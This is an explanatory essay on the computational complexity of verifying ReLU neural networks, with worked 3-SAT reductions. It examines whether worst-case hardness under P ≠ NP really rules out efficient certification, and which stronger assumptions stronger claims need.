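# Does the worst-case hardness of neural network verification make polynomial-time certification impossible if P ≠ NP?

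## The claim and the terms it uses

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as it should on every input in some set. Engineers want such proofs for networks that help to steer cars or advise pilots, because tests can cover only finitely many of the endless possible inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) described an early, much-cited verification program and used it to check prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In an appendix, they argued that the problem their program solves is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a fast method that always solves it correctly would also give us fast methods for thousands of other problems, for which none is known.

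Many writers have gone on to conclude more broadly that nobody can certify neural networks efficiently. The online guide *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* describes the barrier as a "mathematical impossibility (assuming P≠NP)", though it applies the phrase to verifiers that must handle every instance. In *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), the proposition under the heading "when certification cannot scale" covers only verifiers that must settle every case. The conclusion also appears in work on AI safety. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that formal certification of AI alignment over open-ended or unbounded inputs is impossible under standard assumptions, citing the hardness of network verification as one reason. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes the related argument that society demands stronger guarantees as AI systems grow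 more capable, just when checking those guarantees becomes intractable.

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Verifying ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, is NP-hard (or coNP-hard, depending on how one asks the question).
2. P ≠ NP.
3. So no polynomial-time algorithm correctly decides every instance of the verification problem.
4. So polynomial-time certification of neural networks is impossible.

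Step (3) follows almost by definition from (1) and (2). If a polynomial-time algorithm decided every instance, then by the hardness in (1), every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time algorithm, which contradicts (2).

Step (4) is the doubtful one. It replaces "decide" with "certify", and a method can issue guarantees without being able to decide every case. It also drops the word "every". On a weak reading, (4) only restates (3) more loosely, and nobody should object to it. But a reader who worries about a particular system will take (4) to mean that no one can get a guarantee for that system in a reasonable time, and (3) does not mention particular systems. The question here is whether anything like this stronger reading follows, and the answer depends on exactly what the terms mean.

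### Networks and properties

A feedforward neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, from input to output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function to the result. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer often omits it. ReLU is linear except for a kink at zero, and the other operations are linear, so the network's output is a piecewise linear function of its input.

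Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three hidden units, and its output is

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the output is max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs.

A property is a statement of the form "for every input in region X, the output lies in region Y". Linear inequalities usually describe both regions. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) frames verification geometrically, as deciding whether the network maps one polyhedron into another. For the small network above, let X be the square in which both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The property "the output is at most 1" holds, but "the output is at most ½" fails because the input (1, 0)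 gives an output of 1. An input in X for which the property fails is called a counterexample.

The property that researchers study most is local robustness. Take an image classifier f that assigns a score to each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. Take one image x₀ whose label is y₀, and a small number ε. The classifier is locally robust at x₀ if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, the highest-scoring label of f(x) is y₀.

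The condition on x means that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and ε is typically 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. X is the set of all images within this limit, and Y is the set of score lists in which y₀ has the highest score. *The Verification Problem*, another online guide, restates this as minimising the score of y₀ minus the highest other score over all images in X. If the minimum is positive, the classifier is robust at x₀, and if it is negative, the image that attains it is a counterexample.

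Local robustness is a weak property. It requires only that a classifier give the same label to one image and its near neighbours, so a classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat can still be robust. Bollig explains that researchers settle for such properties because nobody can formally define when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could would have little need for the network. In other settings, the natural properties concern safety more directly. For example, Katz and colleagues checked whether the collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead.

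### Verification and certification

Researchers often use "verification" and "certification" as synonyms, but the step from (3) to (4) depends on the difference between them. Verification means deciding whether a given network has a given property. Certification means producing a guarantee that the property holds, using a method that may fail to produce one even when the property holds.

The two differ on Bollig's small network. Suppose a program works out the range of each hidden unit separately. On the square, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 1, ReLU(x₂) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(−x₂) is always 0. The program adds these ranges and correctly computes that the output lies between 0 and 2, which takes only a handful of additions. This certifies the property "the output is at most 2" but not "the output is at most 1", which is also true, because the separate ranges don't capture that the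 first two units cannot both reach 1 on the same input. For the second property, the program can only return "unknown".

For robustness, the same gap appears between two numbers. Let r₀ be the size of the smallest change to the image that alters its label. Verification decides whether r₀ is greater than ε. A certification method computes a number β guaranteed to be no larger than r₀. If β is at least ε, no change smaller than ε can alter the label. If β is less than ε, the result is inconclusive, since r₀ might be much larger than β. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) begin the abstract of *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* with the contrast between finding r₀ exactly, which is hard, and giving a certified lower bound for it, which is possible.

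A verifier may return one of three answers: the property holds, the property fails (with a counterexample), or the result is unknown.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it always reaches a definite yes or no. A verifier that is both is right on every instance, and according to step (3), no polynomial-time algorithm can be both. A fast program can easily be sound by answering "unknown" to everything, but it would be useless. The usefulness of a fast, sound method therefore depends on how often it gives a definite answer, and for how large a network. Such methods are common in practice, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the hardness of the exact problem as the reason for using them.

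Testing, by contrast, uses an attack program to search for a counterexample. If the program finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it finds nothing, the property may still be false. Concluding that the property holds, as *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* puts it, "confuses failure of a heuristic search with a universal quantifier".

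### Decision problems, P and NP

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, each called an instance. For example, "Does this network have this property?" is a decision problem, and one network with one choice of X and Y is an instance. The size of an instance is the number of symbols needed to write it down. Bollig counts the binary digits in every weight and bias. The size doesn't depend on the number of inputs in X, which is normally infinite.

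An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on every instance of size n is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. The class P contains the decision problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves correctly on all instances. Each of the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues checked has 300 ReLU units. A laptop can run 300³ steps, or 27 million, in a moment. An algorithm that tries every combination of "zero" and "positive" for the 300 units takes 2³⁰⁰ steps, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

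The standard example of a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm is 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables, or their negations, by "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all the clauses at once. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, use this instance:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

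The answer is yes, because setting X₁ and X₂ to true satisfies every clause, whatever the other two variables are. With hundreds of variables, finding such an assignment may take a long search, but checking one is quick because it only requires going through the clauses to see that each contains something true.

NP is the class of decision problems in which every instance whose answer is "yes" has a witness, a piece of evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. When the answer is "no", no supposed witness passes the check. For 3-SAT, the witness is a satisfying assignment. A witness's length must also be at most polynomial in the size of the instance, and the first proof that neural network verification is in NP did not establish this. Katz and colleagues used an input to the network as the witness. Such an input is a list of real numbers, and Sälzer and Lange objected that nothing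 in the proof limits how many digits those numbers need. They repaired the proof with a different witness.

The class coNP is defined like NP, except that the "no" instances are the ones with short, quickly checked witnesses. An example is deciding whether a 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that every assignment violates at least one clause. A single satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "no". It is much less clear what short witness would prove a "yes". With three variables, one can list all eight assignments and show that each one fails, but with 300 variables the list is far too long.

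A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If A reduces to B, a polynomial-time algorithm for B can also solve A in polynomial time, once the instance of A has been converted. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The definitions of coNP-hard and coNP-complete are the same with coNP in place of NP. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, a reduction from 3-SAT to another problem is enough to show that the other problem is NP-hard. The hardness proof for ReLU networks uses such a reduction, which converts 3-SAT formulas into networks.

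### One problem under two names

Some papers describe the same verification problem as NP-complete and others as coNP-complete, because there are two ways to ask about a property, and a "yes" to one is a "no" to the other.

| | Looking for a failure | Looking for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does some input in X give an output outside Y? | Does every input in X give an output in Y? |
| "Yes" means | the property fails | the property holds |
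| A counterexample proves | "yes" | "no" |
| Complexity for ReLU networks | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

Katz and colleagues asked the first question. Their program looks for an input that violates the property and reports SAT (satisfiable) if there is one, so a safety engineer hopes for UNSAT. Bollig proves that the "some input" form is NP-complete, which immediately implies that the "every input" form is coNP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) uses the same argument for the networks it studies, and adds that complete verifiers certify the "every input" form. More generally, according to Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), a property of piecewise linear networks with fixed weights is in NP if it begins with a single "there is an input" and in coNP if it begins with a single "for all inputs".

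Step (3) works with either form, because P ≠ NP and P ≠ coNP are equivalent. Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of a polynomial-time algorithm gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the opposite question. If P = NP, then the opposite of any coNP problem is in NP and therefore in P, so the original problem is in P too. Thus P = NP implies P = coNP, and the same reasoning proves the converse.

Some papers confuse the labels "NP-complete" and "coNP-complete". *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) defines a property in the "every input" form and then calls checking it NP-complete, as does *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*. Taken literally, this is a much stronger claim than the hardness proof supports. If a coNP-complete problem were also in NP, the two classes would be equal, and most complexity theorists believe they are not. The mistake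 makes no difference to whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists. It matters when one person has to convince another, because a counterexample is always easy to share and check, while a proof that none exists may be enormously long.

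## Why exact verification is as hard as satisfiability

Proving that ReLU network verification is coNP-complete requires showing that the problem is in coNP and that it is coNP-hard. The hardness proof constructs particular networks, so how widely step (3) applies depends partly on what those networks look like. Throughout, the weights and biases are rational numbers, and X and Y are described by linear inequalities with rational coefficients.

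### A short witness for every failure

When a property is false, the obvious witness is a counterexample. Katz and colleagues used this witness without showing that its length is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. For some other kinds of network, the argument would fail because the counterexample can be too long. For example, a network with about L units that square a number could start from 2, square it L times and subtract the result from its input. The only input that gives an output of zero is then 2 to the power 2ᴸ, which takes more than 2ᴸ binary digits to write down. ReLU networks probably cannot do this, because they only multiply their inputs by fixed weights, but this needs a proof.

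Sälzer and Lange supplied one by changing the witness to a record of whether each ReLU unit is active or inactive at the counterexample. This takes one bit per unit, or 300 bits for one of the aircraft networks. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2024) adds to the witness the index of an inequality of Y that the output violates. Y may consist of many inequalities, and an output lies outside Y if it violates any of them.

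With this record in hand, the kinks disappear. Let s be the weighted sum (plus bias) that enters a unit, and y the unit's output. If the record marks the unit as active, write down

s ≥ 0 and y = s,

and if it marks the unit as inactive, write down

s ≤ 0 and y = 0.

All of these conditions are linear. Together with the inequalities that describe X and the reverse of the violated inequality of Y, they form a linear program, the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions and make some linear expression as large as possible. Algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time. The reversed inequality is strict ("greater than ½", say), while linear programs normally allow only "at least". The standard fix is to require "at least ½ + t", with t at most 1, and maximize t. A counterexample with the recorded pattern exists exactly when the largest possible t is positive.

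Bollig's small network shows the method at work. Its output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), and X is the square in which both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Take the false property "the output is at most ½", and suppose the witness marks the first two units as active and the third as inactive. The output then simplifies to (x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is x₁. The linear program is to maximise t subject to

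0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ ≥ ½ + t.

The conditions on the other two units are redundant here because x₂ is never negative. The best t is ½, at x₁ = 1, so the program has found a counterexample.

The check can succeed exactly when a counterexample exists. If there is a counterexample, its pattern of active and inactive units and the inequality it violates give a program that has a solution with a positive t. Conversely, the conditions force every y to equal the output of its unit, so any solution with a positive t contains a counterexample. This proves that the "some input" form of the problem is in NP, and therefore verification is in coNP.

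For the true property "the output is at most 1", the last condition becomes x₁ ≥ 1 + t, and the largest possible t is 0. This rules out a counterexample in only one pattern. Proving the property this way requires checking that none of the eight patterns of the three units gives a positive t. With n units, a proof by this method may need all 2ⁿ patterns, although a single pattern with a positive t is enough to refute a property. Reluplex, the program of Katz and colleagues, searches the same patterns but splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

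The new witness can also be used to show that the old one, a counterexample, works. By a standard theorem, if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the program. Roughly, this is because some optimal solution solves a subset of the conditions as equations, and Cramer's rule then gives each of its numbers as a ratio of two determinants of the coefficients. The coefficients come from the network and the property, and the program grows only in proportion to them. So every false property has a counterexample short enough to serve as a witness. Sälzer and Lange knew of no argument for this in the first version of their paper, but they derive it as a corollary in the published version.

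Encoding verification as an integer program, as many practical verifiers do, doesn't prove membership in NP for all instances. The encoding represents the state of each unit by a variable that must be 0 or 1, and it requires upper and lower limits on every unit's weighted sum. An unbounded region X may not provide those limits.

### The same conclusion from logic

Wurm's 2026 paper proves membership without constructing a witness. It relies on a theorem from Sontag's *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985) about sentences on real numbers built from addition, order, rational coefficients, "and", "or", "not", and the quantifiers "there is" and "for all". These sentences may multiply a variable by a constant but not by another variable. Sontag showed that the difficulty of deciding whether such a sentence is true depends on how often the two quantifiers alternate at its front. If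 every quantifier is "there is", the problem is NP-complete, and if every quantifier is "for all", it is coNP-complete. Each alternation moves the problem one level up the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes.

A ReLU network fits into this language because y = ReLU(s) means the same as

(s ≥ 0 and y = s) or (s ≤ 0 and y = 0).

Joining one such clause per unit with "and" gives a formula, G, that describes the whole network and whose length is proportional to the network's size. Verification then means deciding whether, for all inputs x and all unit values y, if x is in X and G holds of x and y, then the output part of y is in Y. The unit values can also take "for all" because x determines them. This statement has one block of "for all" quantifiers, so by Sontag's theorem the problem is in coNP.

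Wurm remarks that verification researchers have been "reproving for a decade" the arguments that guess a pattern and solve a linear program, which are the simplest case of Sontag's theorem. The logical route also makes it clear that membership depends on the weights being constants. If the weights are unknowns too, as when one asks whether a hardware fault could make the network unsafe, the units multiply unknowns together, so Sontag's theorem no longer applies and the problem moves into a harder class.

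### The first reduction and the trouble with one half

To prove hardness, it is enough to turn any 3-SAT formula into a network and a property that fails exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Katz and colleagues gave each variable of the formula one input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable has the value 1 − x. If the three literals of a clause (its variables or negated variables) have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the clause has the value

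1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

Each clause's value is 1 if at least one of its literals is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The sum of these values is the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies. If every input is 0 or 1, deciding whether the output can equal m for a formula with m clauses is therefore the same as solving 3-SAT.

But linear inequalities cannot restrict the inputs to 0 and 1, because any region they describe that contains both values also contains everything in between. Those intermediate values break the construction. If every input is ½, every literal is also ½, whether or not it is negated, so the three literals of each clause add up to 1½ and the clause gets the full value of 1. The network's output then indicates that every clause is satisfied, even if the formula is unsatisfiable.

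Katz and colleagues saw the danger. For each input x, they added units that compute

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They meant this to force x to within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that it excludes nothing. At x = ½, for instance, both terms are 0, and 0 is in the permitted range. So the reduction as first written still admits the input with ½ everywhere, and it answers "yes" for every formula.

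The repair is small. Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty expression with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which equals −x below ½ and x − 1 from ½ upwards. It is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring it to be 0 leaves only the inputs that stand for assignments. They never doubted the theorem itself, only the proof. By their account, Katz and colleagues corrected this part in a later version of the paper but left the gap about the length of the witness.

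### A network that counts satisfied clauses

Wurm's 2026 paper instead uses a network that accepts any real inputs but is built so that fractional inputs can satisfy the property only if whole-number inputs also can. The property then needs only one threshold on the network's single output. For a formula with n variables, the network has n inputs and two hidden layers.

The first hidden layer has four units for each variable, two for the variable and two for its negation. If z is the variable's input, the two pairs compute

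pos(z) = 2 ReLU(z − ½) − 2 ReLU(z − 1),

neg(z) = 2 ReLU(½ − z) − 2 ReLU(−z).

The value pos(z) is 0 up to z = ½, rises in a straight line to 1 at z = 1 and stays there. The value neg(z) is its mirror image.

| Input z | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pos(z), value of the variable | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| neg(z), value of its negation | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the input is 0 or 1, the two values match the truth values of a variable and its negation. For inputs in between, at least one of the values is 0, and at ½ both are, so the variable and its negation are both false. This is the main difference from the construction of Katz and colleagues, in which an input of ½ makes both half true.

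The second hidden layer has two units for each clause. If s is the sum of the clause's three literal values, the two units compute

ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1).

This leaves s unchanged when it is between 0 and 1 and reduces any larger value to 1. A clause with three true literals therefore counts the same as a clause with one.

The output unit adds up the values of all the clauses to get M. Its ReLU doesn't change M, since M is never negative. The subtractions in the formulas above need no units of their own, because they become negative weights in the next layer. The network has 4n + 2m + 1 units besides its inputs, and writing it down takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

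Take the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c).

The formula has three variables and two clauses, so the network has 12 + 4 + 1 = 17 units. At the input (1, 0, 0), which makes a true and the other two false, the literals in the first clause have the values 1, 0 and 0, and those in the second have 0, 1 and 0. The values in each clause add up to 1, so the output is 2. The assignment satisfies both clauses, and the input is a counterexample to the property "the output is at most 1".

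At (½, ½, ½), every literal is 0, so both clauses and the output are 0. At (¾, ¼, ½), the literals "a" and "not b" are ½ and the rest are 0. Each clause is then ½, and the output is 1. Rounding this input to the nearest assignment gives (1, 0, 0), where the output is 2. A fractional input can match the output of its rounded version but never exceed it. For example, (¾, ¾, 1) and (1, 1, 1) both give 2.

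To prove this in general, round each input to 1 if it is greater than ½, and to 0 otherwise. Consider any clause that the rounded assignment violates. All three of its literals are false under that assignment. If one of them is a plain variable, its input rounded to 0, so z ≤ ½ and pos(z) = 0. If it is a negated variable, its input rounded to 1, so z > ½ and neg(z) = 0. All three literals therefore have the value 0 at the original, unrounded input, and the clause contributes nothing to M. Each of the other clauses contributes at most 1. Hence

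M(z) ≤ the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies.

When every input is 0 or 1, M equals the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies. So the largest output over all real inputs is the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies at once.

If the formula is satisfiable, some corner of the cube [0, 1]ⁿ gives an output of m. Otherwise, the output is at most m − 1 for every input. So the property "for every input in the cube, the output is at most m − 1" is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Deciding unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, so verification is coNP-hard. Any counterexample has an output above m − 1, so rounding it gives an assignment that satisfies all m clauses.

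### A true property that rests on a contradiction

The smallest natural example of a true property in this family uses three variables and all eight clauses that contain each variable or its negation, from (a or b or c) to (not a or not b or not c). The network has 12 + 16 + 1 = 29 units. Every assignment violates exactly one clause, the one whose literals are all false under that assignment. For example, (1, 0, 0) violates (not a or b or c) and satisfies the other seven. So the output is 7 at each of the eight corners of the cube, and no assignment satisfies the formula.

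By the rounding argument, the output cannot exceed 7 at any other input either, and a direct check confirms this. For each variable, at least one of the two literals has the value 0. One of the eight clauses consists of three such literals, one for each variable, so it contributes 0, and the other seven contribute at most 1 each. At (¾, ¾, ¾), for example, the literals a, b and c have the value ½ and their negations have the value 0. The three clauses with one unnegated variable contribute ½ each, the three with two contribute 1 each, and the clause with all three also contributes 1, for a total of 5½.

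The property "the output is at most 7" is therefore true, but only because the formula is a contradiction. If we remove any one of the eight clauses, the other seven are satisfiable. The corresponding network still reaches 7, which is now the total number of clauses, so the property to check, "the output is at most 6", is false. A program that computes the range of each clause separately cannot distinguish a contradictory set of eight clauses from a satisfiable one, because in both cases it gets a range of 0 to 1 for each clause and an upper bound of 8 on the output.

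The same network can be used to show that local robustness, a property that matters in practice, is also hard to verify. Suppose a classifier has two scores, M for the first label and the constant m − ½ for the second. At the centre of the cube, where every input is ½, M is 0 and the second label wins. Robustness at that point for ε = ½ means that the second label wins everywhere in the cube. If the formula is unsatisfiable, M never exceeds m − 1, so the second label always wins. If the formula is satisfiable, M reaches m at some corner and the first label wins there. The classifier is therefore robust at the centre exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Larger weights in the first layer can shrink the cube to any size, so a small ε such as 8/255 makes the problem no easier in the worst case. Wurm had already proved in the 2024 paper, by a longer chain of reductions, that local robustness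 of this kind is coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

### What kind of network the proof builds

Wurm's proof translates each formula directly into a network, without training data or a task. All the weights between one layer and the next are 0, ±1 or ±2, and all the biases are 0, ±½ or −1. The formula determines which units are connected, so each clause unit receives only the values of the three literals in its clause. The output is a count of satisfied clauses. The proof does not translate trained networks into formulas.

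Researchers who need test cases find this useful. The benchmark in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* includes 96 "SAT ReLU" problems, 48 with a true property and 48 with a false one. Their makers built the networks so that every answer was known in advance.

The weights and biases in Sälzer and Lange's reduction are −1, 0, ½ and 1, and they concede that this exact combination may be unlikely in real applications. So they also proved that verification stays hard when every weight and bias comes from a set of three values: zero, any one negative rational and any one positive rational. Other reductions vary the shape of the network. The one in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* needs only one hidden layer, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) uses very narrow networks, and *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU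 Verification Easy* (2026) builds each clause from four ReLU units.

Sälzer and Lange conclude that practical networks easily meet the requirements for hardness, which is fair for the requirements they list, concerning layers and weights. Having few layers or ordinary-looking weights therefore does not exempt real networks from the worst case. But the hard instances in these proofs also have connections arranged to encode a difficult formula, and a trained network can have the same number of layers and range of weights without that arrangement. An encoded formula can also be easy. The network for the eight clauses encodes a contradiction, and anyone can verify it by evaluating eight corners.

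Katz and colleagues wrote that their NP-completeness result should lead one to expect poor performance in the worst case, but that, as with programs for satisfiability, "the performance in practice can be quite reasonable".

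## What P ≠ NP rules out and what needs a stronger assumption

If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time verifier fails on infinitely many instances, either giving a wrong answer or returning "unknown". Step (3) shows only that each verifier fails at least once. But suppose a polynomial-time verifier failed on only finitely many instances. Adding a table of the correct answers to those instances, and having the program check it first, would remove every failure. The lookup would add only a fixed amount of work, so the program would still run in polynomial time, which contradicts P ≠ NP. The argument requires only that such a table exists, not that anyone knows how to fill it in.

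A verifier that is always right fails by being slow. Whatever polynomial one names, its running time exceeds that polynomial on infinitely many instances.

Infinitely many instances may still be a tiny share of the total. Nobody knows how to deduce from P ≠ NP that a fast verifier must fail on more than, say, one instance in a trillion at each size.

### The order of "every" and "some"

Write A for a polynomial-time algorithm and x for an instance. P ≠ NP implies that

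for every A, there is an x on which A fails.

Someone who applies the result to a particular deployed system needs a different statement:

there is an x on which every A fails.

This second statement is false, whether or not P = NP. If the property in x holds, a program that always prints "the property holds" is correct on x and runs in constant time. If the property fails, a program that always prints one fixed counterexample is also correct on x and runs in constant time. So for each x, some constant-time program gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which one.

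A program with a fixed answer is wrong about most other networks, but adding an exhaustive search makes it a verifier that is sound and complete on all instances and still fast on x. The program first compares its input with x. If they match, it prints the stored answer. Otherwise, it tries every pattern of active and inactive units, as described earlier. The same method works for any finite collection, including every network that any company has deployed so far.

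None of this helps an engineer, because someone has to find the stored answer first, and the program's running time doesn't include that work. But it shows that worst-case hardness is a property of infinite families of instances. No single network is hard for every algorithm, although a particular method can take a very long time on it.

### From growth rates to a single network

"Polynomial" and "exponential" describe how running time grows as instances get larger without limit. A deployed network has a fixed size, and at that size a polynomial-time algorithm may take longer than an exponential-time one.

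An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on a network of n units is polynomial, but on one of the aircraft networks, which has 300 units, it would take about 10²⁴⁸ steps. Trying every pattern would take 2³⁰⁰ steps, or about 10⁹⁰, and this exhaustive search stays faster until networks have about 1,000 units. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/1000) steps is exponential, but it would handle 30,000 units in about a billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

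P ≠ NP rules out an n¹⁰⁰ algorithm but not a 2^(n/1000) one, although the second would be more useful in practice. A lower bound on the running time for a particular network would need explicit constants and would have to apply at that network's size. P ≠ NP provides neither. It is even compatible with a polynomial-time program that is correct on every instance up to any chosen size, since the program can store those answers in a table.

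### Four demands at once

Step (3) rules out a verifier that is sound, is complete, runs in polynomial time, and handles all instances. A verifier can meet any three of these requirements, though sometimes only in a useless way.

A verifier that doesn't have to be sound can answer "the property holds" every time. Treating a passed test as a guarantee is a less extreme case of unsound verification, because tests can miss violations.

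If running time doesn't matter, a verifier can solve every instance by trying every pattern of active and inactive units. Practical complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and discards many of them early. They often finish much faster than in the worst case, but there is no guarantee that they will.

Verification also takes polynomial time when the number of inputs and layers is fixed. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, count the linear pieces of a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n units per hidden layer. There are at most about n^((ℓ−1)d), and a program can check them one at a time. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, for example, each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 100 lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, far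 fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable on/off patterns. But the number of inputs is in the exponent, so the method is infeasible for an image with 3,072 values.

Completeness is the requirement that matters most for step (4), because certification, as defined at the start, does not include it. A sound method that may answer "unknown" can run in polynomial time, as the range calculation on Bollig's small network does. But if P ≠ NP, no such polynomial-time method can certify every true property, because its "unknown" would then always mean "false" and it would decide every instance in polynomial time. Every sound polynomial-time method therefore leaves infinitely many true properties uncertified. Experiments are needed to find out how many it leaves uncertified among the networks people actually train.

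### Stronger claims and the assumptions behind them

People who cite the hardness of verification often mean something stronger than step (3). They may mean that randomness would not help, that safe networks have no short proofs of safety, that verification takes exponential time, or that ordinary networks are hard to verify. Each claim needs its own assumption.

| Claim about ReLU networks | Assumption behind it | Position in December 2026 |
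|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time verifier is right on all instances | P ≠ NP | open |
| No randomised polynomial-time verifier is reliable on all instances | NP ⊄ BPP: some problem in NP has no fast randomised algorithm | open |
| Some true properties have no short proof | NP ≠ coNP | open |
| Verification takes exponential time | Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH): 3-SAT takes exponential time | assumption refuted, claim open |
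| Typical instances are hard | average-case hardness for a stated distribution | open |

**Randomised verifiers.** A randomised algorithm might solve in polynomial time a problem that no deterministic algorithm can. The class BPP contains the decision problems that some randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly on every instance with a probability of at least 2/3 over its coin tosses. Repeating the algorithm can make errors as rare as one likes. For example, if a randomised search finds a counterexample to any false property with a probability of at least 2/3, the chance that 20 independent runs all fail to find one is at most 1 in 3²⁰, or about 1 in 3.5 billion.

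Most engineers would accept a verifier like that, and P ≠ NP alone doesn't exclude it. Excluding it requires assuming that NP is not contained in BPP. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* uses this assumption because the noise in the weights makes the resulting algorithm for NP problems randomised. Most complexity theorists expect that P = BPP, which would make the two assumptions equivalent.

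Even if P ≠ NP, NP could equal coNP. Every true property of a network would then have a short proof that could be checked quickly, and only finding the proof would be hard. The stronger assumption NP ≠ coNP rules this out. It implies that for any proof system with a polynomial-time checker and any polynomial limit on proof length, infinitely many true properties have no proof within the limit.

**Typical instances.** All the assumptions so far concern the worst case, and nobody knows how to derive average-case hardness from them. Russell Impagliazzo's list of five possible worlds includes one in which P ≠ NP but the instances that arise in practice are easy. To claim that typical networks are hard to verify, one must specify a distribution of networks and assume that verification is hard for it. Random 3-SAT formulas are a common choice in complexity theory, but Wurm's reduction would turn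 them into random networks that encode formulas, and trained networks are not produced that way.

Every assumption in the table implies P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP is not known to imply any of the others. NP ⊄ BPP implies P ≠ NP because every problem in P is also in BPP. NP ≠ coNP implies P ≠ NP because if P equalled NP, NP would also equal coNP. Average-case hardness against randomised algorithms implies NP ⊄ BPP, because an algorithm that is reliable on every instance is reliable on typical ones. No implication is known in either direction between NP ⊄ BPP and NP ≠ coNP.

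### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial running times. It is compatible with a verifier that takes n^(log₂ n) steps for a network of n units, which grows faster than any polynomial. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10²⁰ steps, which would take about four minutes on a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second.

Researchers relied on ETH to exclude running times like this. ETH, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is the assumption that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case on formulas with n variables. A stronger version, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), concerns formulas with longer clauses. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

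ETH is false. OpenAI announced the refutation on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. News stories about the fall of a nearly 30-year-old assumption in computer science, such as 机器之心's *OpenAI掀翻计算机科学30年基石，还解决了挂谷猜想* (2026), refer to this result. According to that article, an OpenAI model produced the argument on 16 October and a version in the proof-checking language Lean the next day. OpenAI then invited three complexity theorists, including Impagliazzo and Paturi, to organise a review.

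The refutation affects both versions of the hypothesis. As Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explain, SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false as well. The new algorithm works for any fixed clause length and even counts the satisfying assignments. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes ETH, also with a Lean proof. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof, which Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes as simpler.

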